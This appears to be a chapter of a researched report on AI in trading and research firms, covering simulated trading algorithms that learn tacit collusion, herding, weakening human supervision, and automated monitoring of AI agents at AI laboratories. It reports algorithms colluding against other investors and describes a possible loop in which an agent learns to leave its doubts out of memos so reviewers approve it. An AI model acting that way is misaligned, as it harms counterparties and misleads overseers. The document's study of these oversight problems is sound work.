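In the working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning programs would learn to place the smaller orders. As of July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise the paper.

In each round of the simulation, two programs receive the true value of a new asset and choose how much to buy or sell. "Noise traders" place random orders at the same time. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets a price, trying to avoid holding a large stock of the asset and to keep the price close to its true value. Other investors then trade at that price, ignoring news and buying more when the price is low, as some retail investors who follow price charts might. Each program stores the last round's price and true value.

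The programs colluded across a wide range of conditions. With little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, Δ averaged about 0.75, but the programs earned only about 10% more than they would have under competition. The share example gives nearly the same figure. Perfect collusion raises each trader's profit from $16,000 to $18,000, so a Δ of 0.75 gives a profit of $17,500, or 9.4% more than under competition.

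Collusion also made prices less accurate. In the example, the price stops $6 short of the true value instead of $4. In the simulation, when the programs colluded more, pricing errors were larger and random orders moved prices more. The programs' profits came from the investors who ignored news and, when there was a lot of noise trading, partly from the noise traders. The market maker roughly broke even.

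### Learned punishment and a shared mistake

The programs reached these profits in two ways, depending on the market. In markets with little noise and many investors who ignore news, they learned to punish aggressive trading. A program cannot see its rival's order, but it can compare the last price with the last true value. If the price moved a long way towards the true value, somebody probably traded aggressively.

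Early in training, when both programs act mostly at random, large orders earn the most. They then settle on large orders, and their profits fall because they compete with each other. Through occasional experiments, they find that small orders do better after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders also keep the next price move moderate, so the pattern reinforces itself. After a big price move, large orders are still the best choice, and this works as a punishment.

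Dou and colleagues checked this by adding an unexpected order to the market. The programs did not respond to an order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded aggressively for roughly two rounds, by about the same amount each time. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, Δ dropped to zero.

In noisy markets the price says too little about the rival's order for punishment to work, but the programs still earned more than under competition, because of a flaw in how they learn. In the share example, suppose that noise traders push the price up or down by $10 at random and that the other trader buys 3,000 shares. The results are then:

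| Order | Noise traders buy | Noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 shares | −$12,000 | +$48,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,000 shares | −$20,000 | +$60,000 | $20,000 |

The larger order is better on average, but its bad results are worse. A program that tries it and loses $20,000 sharply lowers its estimate of the order's value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If it makes $60,000 instead, it repeats the order many times and corrects its estimate. Over time, the programs all come to undervalue large orders, and they all profit because they share this error.

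When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively in a noisy market, it earned more that round, its rival did not respond, and the program then went back to small orders. The same happened at every noise level in markets where few investors ignore news. In those markets, the market maker concentrates on guessing the asset's true value, so informed traders have to keep their orders small to hide what they know, and noise dominates the price.

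| | Learned punishment | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise, many investors who ignore news | A lot of noise, or few such investors |
| Response to an aggressive rival | Aggressive trading for about two rounds | None |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | More collusion | Almost none |

The difference matters for supervision. A firm whose system suffers from the learning bias could earn $20,000 instead of $18,000 by trading more, so it has a selfish reason to test larger orders and fix the problem. Calvano and colleagues similarly expect firms to drop algorithms that perform badly. But where a rival's system punishes aggressive trading, larger orders are profitable only briefly, and a firm that tests them will conclude that its system is already trading the right amount.

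### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Two traders at rival firms who agreed by telephone to keep their orders small could face prosecution, but if their systems learn to do the same, there may be no agreement to prosecute. According to Dou and colleagues, competition law depends on finding communication or evidence of shared intent, so it leaves collusion between AI systems largely unaddressed.

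People who coordinate prices can leave evidence of it. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. US investigators later had recordings of dealers' phone calls. Q-learning programs leave no such recordings, and their tables of numbers contain no statement of intent.

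Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, since the word implies a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues say there isn't one. Economists use the word more broadly, but many would still exclude the learning bias because it involves no punishment. The label doesn't change how much the investors on the other side of the trades lose, but a firm might use Brown's objection as a defence in court.

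This defence gives a firm a reason to supervise less. Suppose that a supervisor costs $200,000 a year and that tacit collusion adds $3 million a year to profits. If she discovers the collusion and reports it, the firm can either stop it and lose the $3 million, or let it continue with a written record that it knew. A court might treat that record as evidence of intent, although knowing about a pattern is not the same as agreeing to it. The firm may therefore be better off if she never looks. Including the lost profits, she could cost it as much as $3.2 million a year.

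UK regulators have said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce a firm's responsibility. This prevents a firm from blaming the machine for an unlawful act, but it doesn't make tacit collusion unlawful. Some firms would still investigate signs of it, because they fear a change in the law or damage to their reputation if somebody else discovers the pattern.

Ordinary human approval would probably not catch learned punishment. The supervisor sees a proposal to buy 3,000 shares, well within the firm's limits, so the system looks prudent. To detect it, she would have to repeat the researchers' experiment by giving a copy of the system an unusually large price move and checking whether its orders then jump for a round or two. A firm that would rather not know the result has little reason to pay for this test.

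### How much the simulations say about real markets

Calvano and colleagues' sellers took about 850,000 rounds to train with typical settings, which is 97 years at one price change an hour, though prices started to rise much earlier. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. A system that made a thousand decisions a second throughout every trading day would finish 20 million rounds in under a day, but 50 billion would take about eight and a half years, and no real market stays the same for that long.

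Firms can avoid the wait by training in a simulation, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But a fund has to invent the rivals in its simulation. Its system may learn to cooperate with them and then meet real competitors that behave quite differently.

Real markets also usually have more than two informed traders. Dou and colleagues tested up to nine and found that collusion generally weakened as the number grew. However, larger groups also have more to gain from colluding, because they compete away more of their profit. In the share example, perfect collusion would raise profits above the competitive level by 12.5% with two traders and by 56% with four. Four traders who achieved only 17% of the possible gain would therefore raise their profits by about the same percentage as two who achieved 75%.

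The simulations include no human trader who studies the programs and tries to beat them. In the share example, a newcomer who noticed that the price always stopped at $106 could keep buying until it approached $112. The programs' extra profit would shrink, and they could not punish her if she didn't mind lower profits for a few rounds. Competition from such newcomers is probably the strongest protection in large, open markets, but it is weaker where few firms have the necessary data or speed, as in the London races.

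It is also uncertain whether the results apply to AI agents built on language models, which don't learn from millions of rounds of profit and loss. They may not need that experience, because the text they were trained on already covers pricing and competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such agents also set prices above the competitive level in simulations, without instructions to collude.

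The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted it. They also couldn't see how the software worked, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

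There is less evidence from financial markets. Dou and colleagues cite research by Chen, Peng and Zhou, which found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from retail investors who follow price charts. This matches who loses in Dou and colleagues' simulation, but such strategies could earn those profits without collusion. Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess, and that seems true of trading too.

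### When systems sell at the same time

Herding also involves systems acting together, but it usually hurts the firms that own them. Suppose ten funds hold the same share, and each fund's system has a 5% chance of selling $100 million of it on any given day. If the systems work independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is about one in ten trillion. If they all follow the same signal, it is 5%. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, so a supervisor who looks only at her own fund's records can't tell whether the systems are herding.

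Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same asset, and each fund's sale lowers the price by 0.2%. If all ten sell, the price falls by 2% and each fund loses $2 million. Each sale costs the fund that makes it $200,000 and the other nine a total of $1.8 million, so a fund has only a tenth of the incentive to avoid selling alongside the others that it would have if it bore the whole loss. Whoever buys at the low price gains what the sellers lose, so the harm to society is much smaller than the funds' losses, unless the fall forces others to sell or puts a firm out of business.

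The usual worry is that firms will buy the same models. The FSB lists correlation between markets as one of four weaknesses that AI could make worse, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a report from the Spanish research foundation Funcas. The October survey found that UK firms already rely on a few suppliers. But two funds can give the same model different data and instructions, and an experiment published by the European Central Bank (ECB) on 21 May 2026 suggests that identical models don't always act alike even with identical instructions.

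*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI investors decide whether to keep their shares in a mutual fund or redeem them for cash. A fund with bad enough investments fails whatever the investors do, and one with good enough investments survives even if everyone redeems. In between, the fund survives if investors stay and fails if they all redeem, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. The researchers ran the experiment with Q-learning programs and then with language models.

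The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive and they had no good reason to leave. Redeeming always paid a small, certain amount, whereas staying sometimes paid nothing because the fund defaulted. Each default lowered the value the programs put on staying, until they stopped trying it. This closely resembles the learning bias in Dou and colleagues' noisy markets, where bad luck discouraged the programs from placing large orders, although the excessive caution increased those traders' profits and left the fund's investors worse off.

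The language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, their choices were hard to predict because some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' expectations became more alike and they tended to act together. The same information made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

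These results suggest that sharing a model does not always produce herding. They also show that systems can herd without sharing a model, if each has learned the same lesson from similar losses. But the game is much simpler than a real fund run. It has no human investors, and few real investors experience enough defaults to learn as the Q-learning programs did.

Computer-driven funds herded long before there were AI agents. From 7 to 9 August 2007, many funds that used statistical models to trade American shares suffered large losses at once, and on 10 August prices largely bounced back. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who reconstructed the episode, thought it probably began when one large fund sold its holdings quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held and led some of them to sell too. Managers who intervened to cut their positions during the fall missed much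 of the recovery. Each had good reason to reduce her own fund's risk, but their sales added to other funds' losses.

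## Why a human supervisor may stop supervising

The managers who intervened in August 2007 had noticed that something was wrong. A firm that pays someone to approve an AI agent's trades can't be sure that person will notice a problem. The approver may have too many proposals to read, trust the agent too readily, or no longer know the work well enough to spot a mistake, while clients and regulators would still see that the firm employs a human supervisor.

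### 2,000 proposals in a seven-hour day

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 proposals a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to review each. In seven hours she can review 210, or 10.5% of them. The firm has four ways to deal with the other 1,790.

A firm with one reviewer can hire nine more for $1.8 million a year, at $200,000 each. However, ten people reading separately may miss an error that one person reading every proposal would notice. If 300 proposals rest on the same wrong figure, each reviewer sees only about 30 of them.

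The firm can have its supervisor read a random sample of 210 of the 2,000 proposals and let the rest go ahead. A sample is good at finding common errors. If 20 of the proposals share a fault, there is an 89% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. But if a single proposal would bankrupt the firm, there is only a 10.5% chance that she reads it in time. In an earlier example, human approval cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. If each failure comes from one bad trade and she reads a tenth of the trades, the chance falls only to about 1.9%.

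The firm can also raise the threshold for review so that only the 210 largest proposals reach her. This adds nothing to salaries and focuses her attention on the trades where a mistake would cost the most. But if the other proposals average $20,000, the agent makes $35.8 million of trades a day that nobody has reviewed.

She can instead approve all 2,000, which leaves 12.6 seconds for each. The firm still pays her salary and still delays its trades, but it gets almost no protection. It may even be worse off than a firm without a reviewer if it lets the agent trade larger sums because it believes someone is checking.

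A firm can drift into approving proposals unread without anyone deciding to. The agent may make 200 proposals a day at first and 2,000 a day after a year, while the firm still has one reviewer. If she has to write a page of reasons for each rejection but can approve with a click, she has little incentive to slow things down. Even if she reads nothing, the firm can truthfully tell clients that a person approves every trade, and it has someone to blame when one goes wrong.

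### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss errors. The approver at a fund like Poesis may see only 66 trades a year. If 1% of them are seriously wrong, she will see a bad one about once every 18 months, after approving roughly 100 good ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students for it in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some students had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

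Attention also fades. In 1948 Norman Mackworth, studying why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied people who had to take over a navigation task when an automated system failed. Those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people had been receiving information passively instead of working on the problem. An approver who reads an agent's finished reasoning is in a similar position.

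Skill can decline over months or years. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. A 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland found signs of this. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI system that helps spot growths, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the decline.

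None of these experiments took place on a trading desk. An approver there does see whether each trade made money, but the result often doesn't reflect the quality of the decision, so she learns slowly from it. A fund that has replaced its analysts has also lost the job in which its next approver would have learned to judge a company.

### The argument that agents wear out their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An agent's user often has to supervise it while relying on it for her own work. To supervise it properly, she has to follow its plan, its choice of tools and its intermediate results, which appear faster than she can read them. She also gets repeated requests for permission, and after enough of them she stops paying close attention, which is known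 as approval fatigue.

A human supervisor may start to take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Each shortcut saves time but gives the supervisor less practice at checking, so she is less able to catch the next error.

Training could weaken human supervision further. Suppose an agent can describe the same trade in a long memo that lists three doubts or in a short, confident one. If reviewers approve 80% of the long memos and 95% of the short ones, and the developer trains the agent on approvals, it will learn to leave out the doubts. A system trained only on trading profit would not learn this, but the language model that explains its trades might. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but don't report a case of it.

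This position paper reports no new experiment. It cites good evidence for automation bias, which researchers have studied for decades. Its evidence on AI agents is newer and weaker, and includes programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. It also cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether a trader will notice a bad order.

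Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds, rather than only evaluate results. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. These are good reasons not to count on people adapting, though a firm could also change the reviewer's job.

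Proposed remedies would do a good deal to keep a human supervisor engaged. A reviewer could write down her view before seeing the agent's, regularly do the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. The firm could plant errors for her to find, as an auditor might and as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. It could also bar anyone from approving a trade from which they personally profit.

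These measures cost money and take time. If a reviewer paid $200,000 a year spends one day in ten working without AI, the firm pays $20,000 a year for that practice. If she spends six minutes on each proposal instead of two because she forms her own view first, she reviews 70 a day instead of 210. A firm can therefore improve her judgement only by giving her fewer proposals or hiring more people.

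### A company where output doubled

Programmers usually ask a colleague to review a change to shared code before merging it into the product, and their software records what the colleague does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to study 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

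By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up 2.09-fold from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of the rise may have had causes other than AI, and the study's main estimate is that using AI increased submissions 1.46-fold. The company's total changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
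|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a human reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers as a group are doing more careful work, but it covers a much smaller share of the changes. The typical reviewer still comments on about three changes a month, but approves roughly twice as many as before without comment.

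He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that review was holding up, because developers should have had to undo and repair more code if reviewers had been letting more faulty code through. After the order to double output, AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer to merge after a person started reviewing them. The AI tools may also have caught errors that people used to catch.

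The same figures could also mean that errors were going unseen. The merge rate doesn't measure how many faults reviewers missed, because it includes every change they let through. Developers undo a faulty change only when somebody notices the fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. Suppose 4% of changes used to be faulty and developers noticed half of the faults, so they undid 2% of changes. If 8% are now faulty and developers notice only a quarter, they still undo 2%. But unnoticed faults have risen from 2 to 6 per 100 changes, and because there are 3.1 times as many changes, the total number of unnoticed faults is about nine times as high. He and colleagues had no data on unnoticed faults. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out some harm.

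Other studies of code review have had mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers across 224 organisations were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests they were paying less attention. But comments also became rarer on changes with no sign of AI use. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes by four of five coding agents received more comments on average than human changes, though changes by all five were merged faster.

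Skipping review can also be a sensible choice. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Projects that do skip review seem to do so where the risk is lower. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

A trading firm has less room for unnoticed errors than the software company had, because a programmer can often undo a faulty change a week later, while a trader who has bought the wrong shares can only sell them at whatever price the market offers.

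### Moving people instead of removing them

Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 questioned human approval, and several favoured monitoring and guardrails. Several also said that their usual way of validating models, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as AI agents spread. The participants came from large international banks, smaller and UK-focused banks, and insurers, which had a reason to question human approval because it costs them money. The Bank's summary lists no session for hedge funds or specialist trading firms.

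The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record similar doubts in a group that advises the Bank and the FCA. Members said that human approval may come under strain as firms move agents from the back office to dealing with markets. In June, according to the Bank of England, members said that human approval was widely relied on but might not be practical everywhere. Sarah Breeden said much the same that month about approving every action.

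If people can't approve everything, a firm can have them set position limits beforehand, approve only the largest trades, respond to alerts, or look after automated monitors. A mistake at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 shows how these controls can fail, although no AI agent was involved. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed a number into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the system displayed 711 warnings in one box, with only 18 visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Fixed limits blocked more than half of the order, but $196 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest about 15 minutes later. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm £33.9 million,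 and the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £27.8 million.

Position limits work well against errors like this because they apply to every order, however tired the supervisor is. A fixed limit on the total value of an order would have stopped all $444 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had one, but the desk that made the mistake did not. Its limit for a single share was $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million. But limits don't stop a bad trade that stays within them. An agent with a $10 million limit can still put $4 million into the wrong company, or lose $50,000 every day.

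Requiring approval only above a threshold gives the reviewer time to think. If 20 of the agent's 2,000 daily proposals exceed $1 million, she can spend 21 minutes on each. The FSB's June draft suggests approval by one or two people for large transactions, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. But a threshold misses small errors that add up. If the agent makes the same $20,000 mistake 500 times, it has misplaced $10 million without anyone's approval. A firm can reduce this risk by also requiring approval once the agent's trades in one share reach $1 million in total. Reviewers may still overlook a large figure. The FCA (2024) found that after the 711 warnings, Citigroup's system showed the trader a final confirmation with the order's total value, and the order still went ahead.

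Automated monitors can check all 2,000 proposals and alert a person to the suspicious ones. Suppose two proposals a day are seriously wrong, and a monitor flags 95% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones. It will flag about 102 a day, which one reviewer can read in under three and a half hours. The firm gets most of the benefit of ten reviewers from one person working half a day. But about 98% of the alerts are false alarms, so the reviewer may start dismissing them unread, leaving the firm without effective human supervision again.

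At Citigroup, alerts failed even though people were there to receive them. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for colleagues on leave, did not react to 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. The trader who had entered the mistaken order was the first to find the error, perhaps because the trader knew what the order was supposed to be. An AI agent's supervisor may not know this unless she has formed her own view of the trade.

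A monitor can also miss kinds of error that its designers did not expect, and a second monitor helps only if it catches some of the errors the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 5% of bad proposals together let through only 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% if they are built on the same model and miss the same proposals. Someone therefore has to keep testing the monitors, for example with planted errors, and revise the limits when the fund or the market changes.

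The firm could replace its ten reviewers with two people, one to set limits and approve large trades and one to test the monitors and answer their alerts. It would then spend $400,000 a year instead of $2 million, and may well be safer if both people do their jobs. But a firm that wants to save money can dismiss the reviewers and never fill the new posts. Firms in the October survey reported ongoing monitoring much less often than human approval, so many of them would have little other oversight if they stopped approving trades today.

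## Research organisations: quantitative research groups and AI laboratories

A research group that stops checking its AI agents' work may not notice a problem for years, whereas a trading firm that stops approving orders can lose money within minutes. The group's agents produce ideas, trading formulas or new AI models, and a bad formula does no damage until somebody trades on it. Checking each step therefore seems to protect very little when the group pays for it. Outsiders are poorly placed to ask for more checks because they see a fund's returns or a laboratory's finished model but few of the failed experiments behind them.

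### How a program searches for trading formulas

*Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that write trading formulas. Each formula combines market data, mathematical operations and time windows to give every share a score. A simple one divides each share's closing price today by its price five days ago, then ranks the shares so that those that fell most score highest. A fund using this formula would buy those shares and bet against the ones that rose most.

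Changing the window from five days to 20, or the data from prices to trading volumes, makes a new formula. With 10 kinds of data, 20 operations and 10 windows, there are 2,000 formulas of this simple kind, and adding any two together gives about 2 million more. Yu and colleagues say most valid formulas are useless because they make no economic sense, give unstable results, duplicate other formulas or can't be traded.

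A search program writes a batch of formulas, tests them on past data, keeps the best and uses those to write the next batch. Genetic programming, one of the older methods, swaps parts between good formulas or changes a part at random. A language model can instead propose a formula based on text about markets, then revise it using the test result. More autonomous systems also store what they have learned and adapt the search when markets change, so a researcher no longer has to choose what to test next.

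A common test score is the correlation between a formula's ratings and the returns that follow, which is also how Grinold's law measures skill. Yu and colleagues treat it as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true usefulness + noise

A program that keeps the highest-scoring formulas tends to keep the luckiest ones. If luck accounts for 90% of the variation in scores and the average formula has a true correlation of zero, a formula with an observed correlation of 0.05 has an expected true correlation of only 0.005.

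### Fifty false discoveries in a thousand

If a worthless formula has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 50 of 1,000 worthless formulas will pass. Half of these will have lost money consistently, but the program can reverse their trades. If the program also tests 10 formulas that work, and the test detects 80% of them, another eight will pass. The researcher then has 58 promising formulas, and 86% of them are worthless.

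Over ten years of past data, the best of the worthless strategies will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, which is better than the 0.78 that Rasekhschaffe's slower strategy earned after costs.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a formula passes only if luck would produce its result 0.005% of the time. The chance that even one worthless formula passes is then at most 5%, but a formula that works needs many more years of data to prove itself:

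| Formulas tested | Worthless ones that pass without correction | Best Sharpe ratio by luck over ten years | t needed after correction | Data needed if the true Sharpe ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.96 | 3.8 years |
| 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 12 years |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 25 years |

The last column shows how many years of data a working formula needs to have an even chance of passing. Testing 100,000 formulas instead of 1,000 adds only nine years to the requirement, so a very wide search could still succeed, but a pattern in share prices may well disappear within 25 years. The correction is also too strict when formulas overlap, because 1,000 variations on one idea amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

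Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder rule in 1995, which limits the expected proportion of false discoveries. To keep that proportion at 10%, the program ranks its 1,000 results from strongest to weakest. The tenth result must be strong enough that luck would produce it at most 0.1% of the time, the twentieth at most 0.2%, and so on. The program accepts everything down to the last result that meets the threshold for its rank. Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu counted over 300 published explanations of stock returns and suggested in 2016 that any new one should have a t-statistic above 3.

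A firm can also hold back its most recent data and use them only to test the formulas that passed the first test. Two or three of the 50 worthless formulas would pass this second test at the 5% level. But if an agent can see the result, revise a worthless formula and try again, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 64%. The firm therefore has to prevent the agent from accessing the held-back data. Even this may not be enough with a language model, because its training data may have included text about the same period.

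Corrections like Bonferroni's work only if the reviewer knows how many tests the agent ran, so separate software that the agent can't change should keep the count.

### What a human reviewer adds

Software can count tests and apply thresholds more reliably than a person can, but a person is more useful for judging which ideas deserve a test. Suppose a researcher reads all 1,010 formulas before testing and throws out those with no plausible reason to work. If she keeps 100, including eight of the 10 good ones, about six good formulas and five worthless ones will pass at the 5% level. The worthless share falls from 86% to 42%. At five minutes a formula, this takes her 84 hours and costs about $8,400. The benefit depends on her judgement, and a researcher who kept only one of the 10 good formulas would make the results worse.

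Reading the 58 survivors after the test is less effective because she already knows they made money on past data and can usually think of a reason why they should have. She can do more good then by checking facts, such as whether the data were available on the day of the trade and whether the fund could have borrowed the shares it bet against. Explicit formulas help because she can read exactly what each one does.

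A fund that trades its own money has good reason to pay for such checks, because a worthless formula costs it trading fees and ties up its capital. The incentive is weaker for a fund that shows backtests to potential clients, since a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 attracts investors whether or not it came from luck.

AI laboratories can also be misled by a good test score. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave nine Claude agents a problem in AI safety research, and they beat the human result by a wide margin on small open-source models. But when Anthropic applied their best method to one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement, according to gentic.news (2026), a machine-written summary. The method may suit only small models, or the agents may have found something that worked only on that test.

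### What agents do at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI worked at level 4, or at level 3 with closer human direction, in over 90% of the research. It had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

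About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People couldn't approve every action, so software checked each one before an agent carried it out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. Other software examines agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of these. One employee could read ten a day carefully, so the quality of human supervision depends mostly on whether the software picks the right 50.

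OpenAI had announced 11 days earlier that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

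On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's text doesn't give the overall success rate for these tasks, but if it were 70%, the agents would have completed fewer than 35% of them without help.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, compares the tasks the company gives Claude with those it gives employees. A new employee might fix a broken button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. People still make most of the senior decisions. For example, high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions.

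Both companies measured their own automation. Anthropic examined its work records, including Slack messages, and OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. The companies also have conflicting reasons to skew the figures, because high automation may impress investors and low automation may reassure regulators.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The review gives some grounds for caution about the September figures, but it came before them and doesn't show that they are wrong.

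### Why a laboratory might drop approval

A laboratory with thousands of agents can run short of human attention. According to a company study covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human instructions, decisions, feedback or approval. At that rate, an agent in a ten-hour session would work for two hours and wait for eight. If half the waiting was for approval, dropping approval would cut the session to six hours.

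An engineer can run other agents in the meantime, so the waiting may waste little of her time, but she then has more agents to answer. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that one engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Similarly, reviewers' workloads doubled at the software company that told its engineers to double their output.

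Faster research is especially valuable to a laboratory because a better model also speeds up work on the next one. Anthropic made this argument to investors in the filing for its stock market listing, saying that the computing power it devotes to internal use of Claude "compounds these gains" and strengthens its lead (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Valued at customer prices, that internal use has exceeded Anthropic's monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay, since April 2026. Anthropic also warned in the filing that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk. The filing is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a blog post would be, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in one, though Anthropic could be wrong about how much the gains compound.

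Compounding also makes a laboratory fall further behind when it pauses. Suppose two laboratories have equally capable models, and that capability, however they measure it, doubles every six months. If one laboratory stops for six weeks, the other will be 17% ahead. If AI agents shorten the doubling time to three months, the same pause will put the other 38% ahead. A laboratory therefore has more to lose from pausing just when its agents are doing more of the research and may need more supervision. The gap would be smaller in a real pause, because staff would carry on with other useful work.

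### Competition and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, once included a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The website The State of AI reports that in June Anthropic again declined to commit to stopping alone, arguing that this would change who leads and achieve little else.

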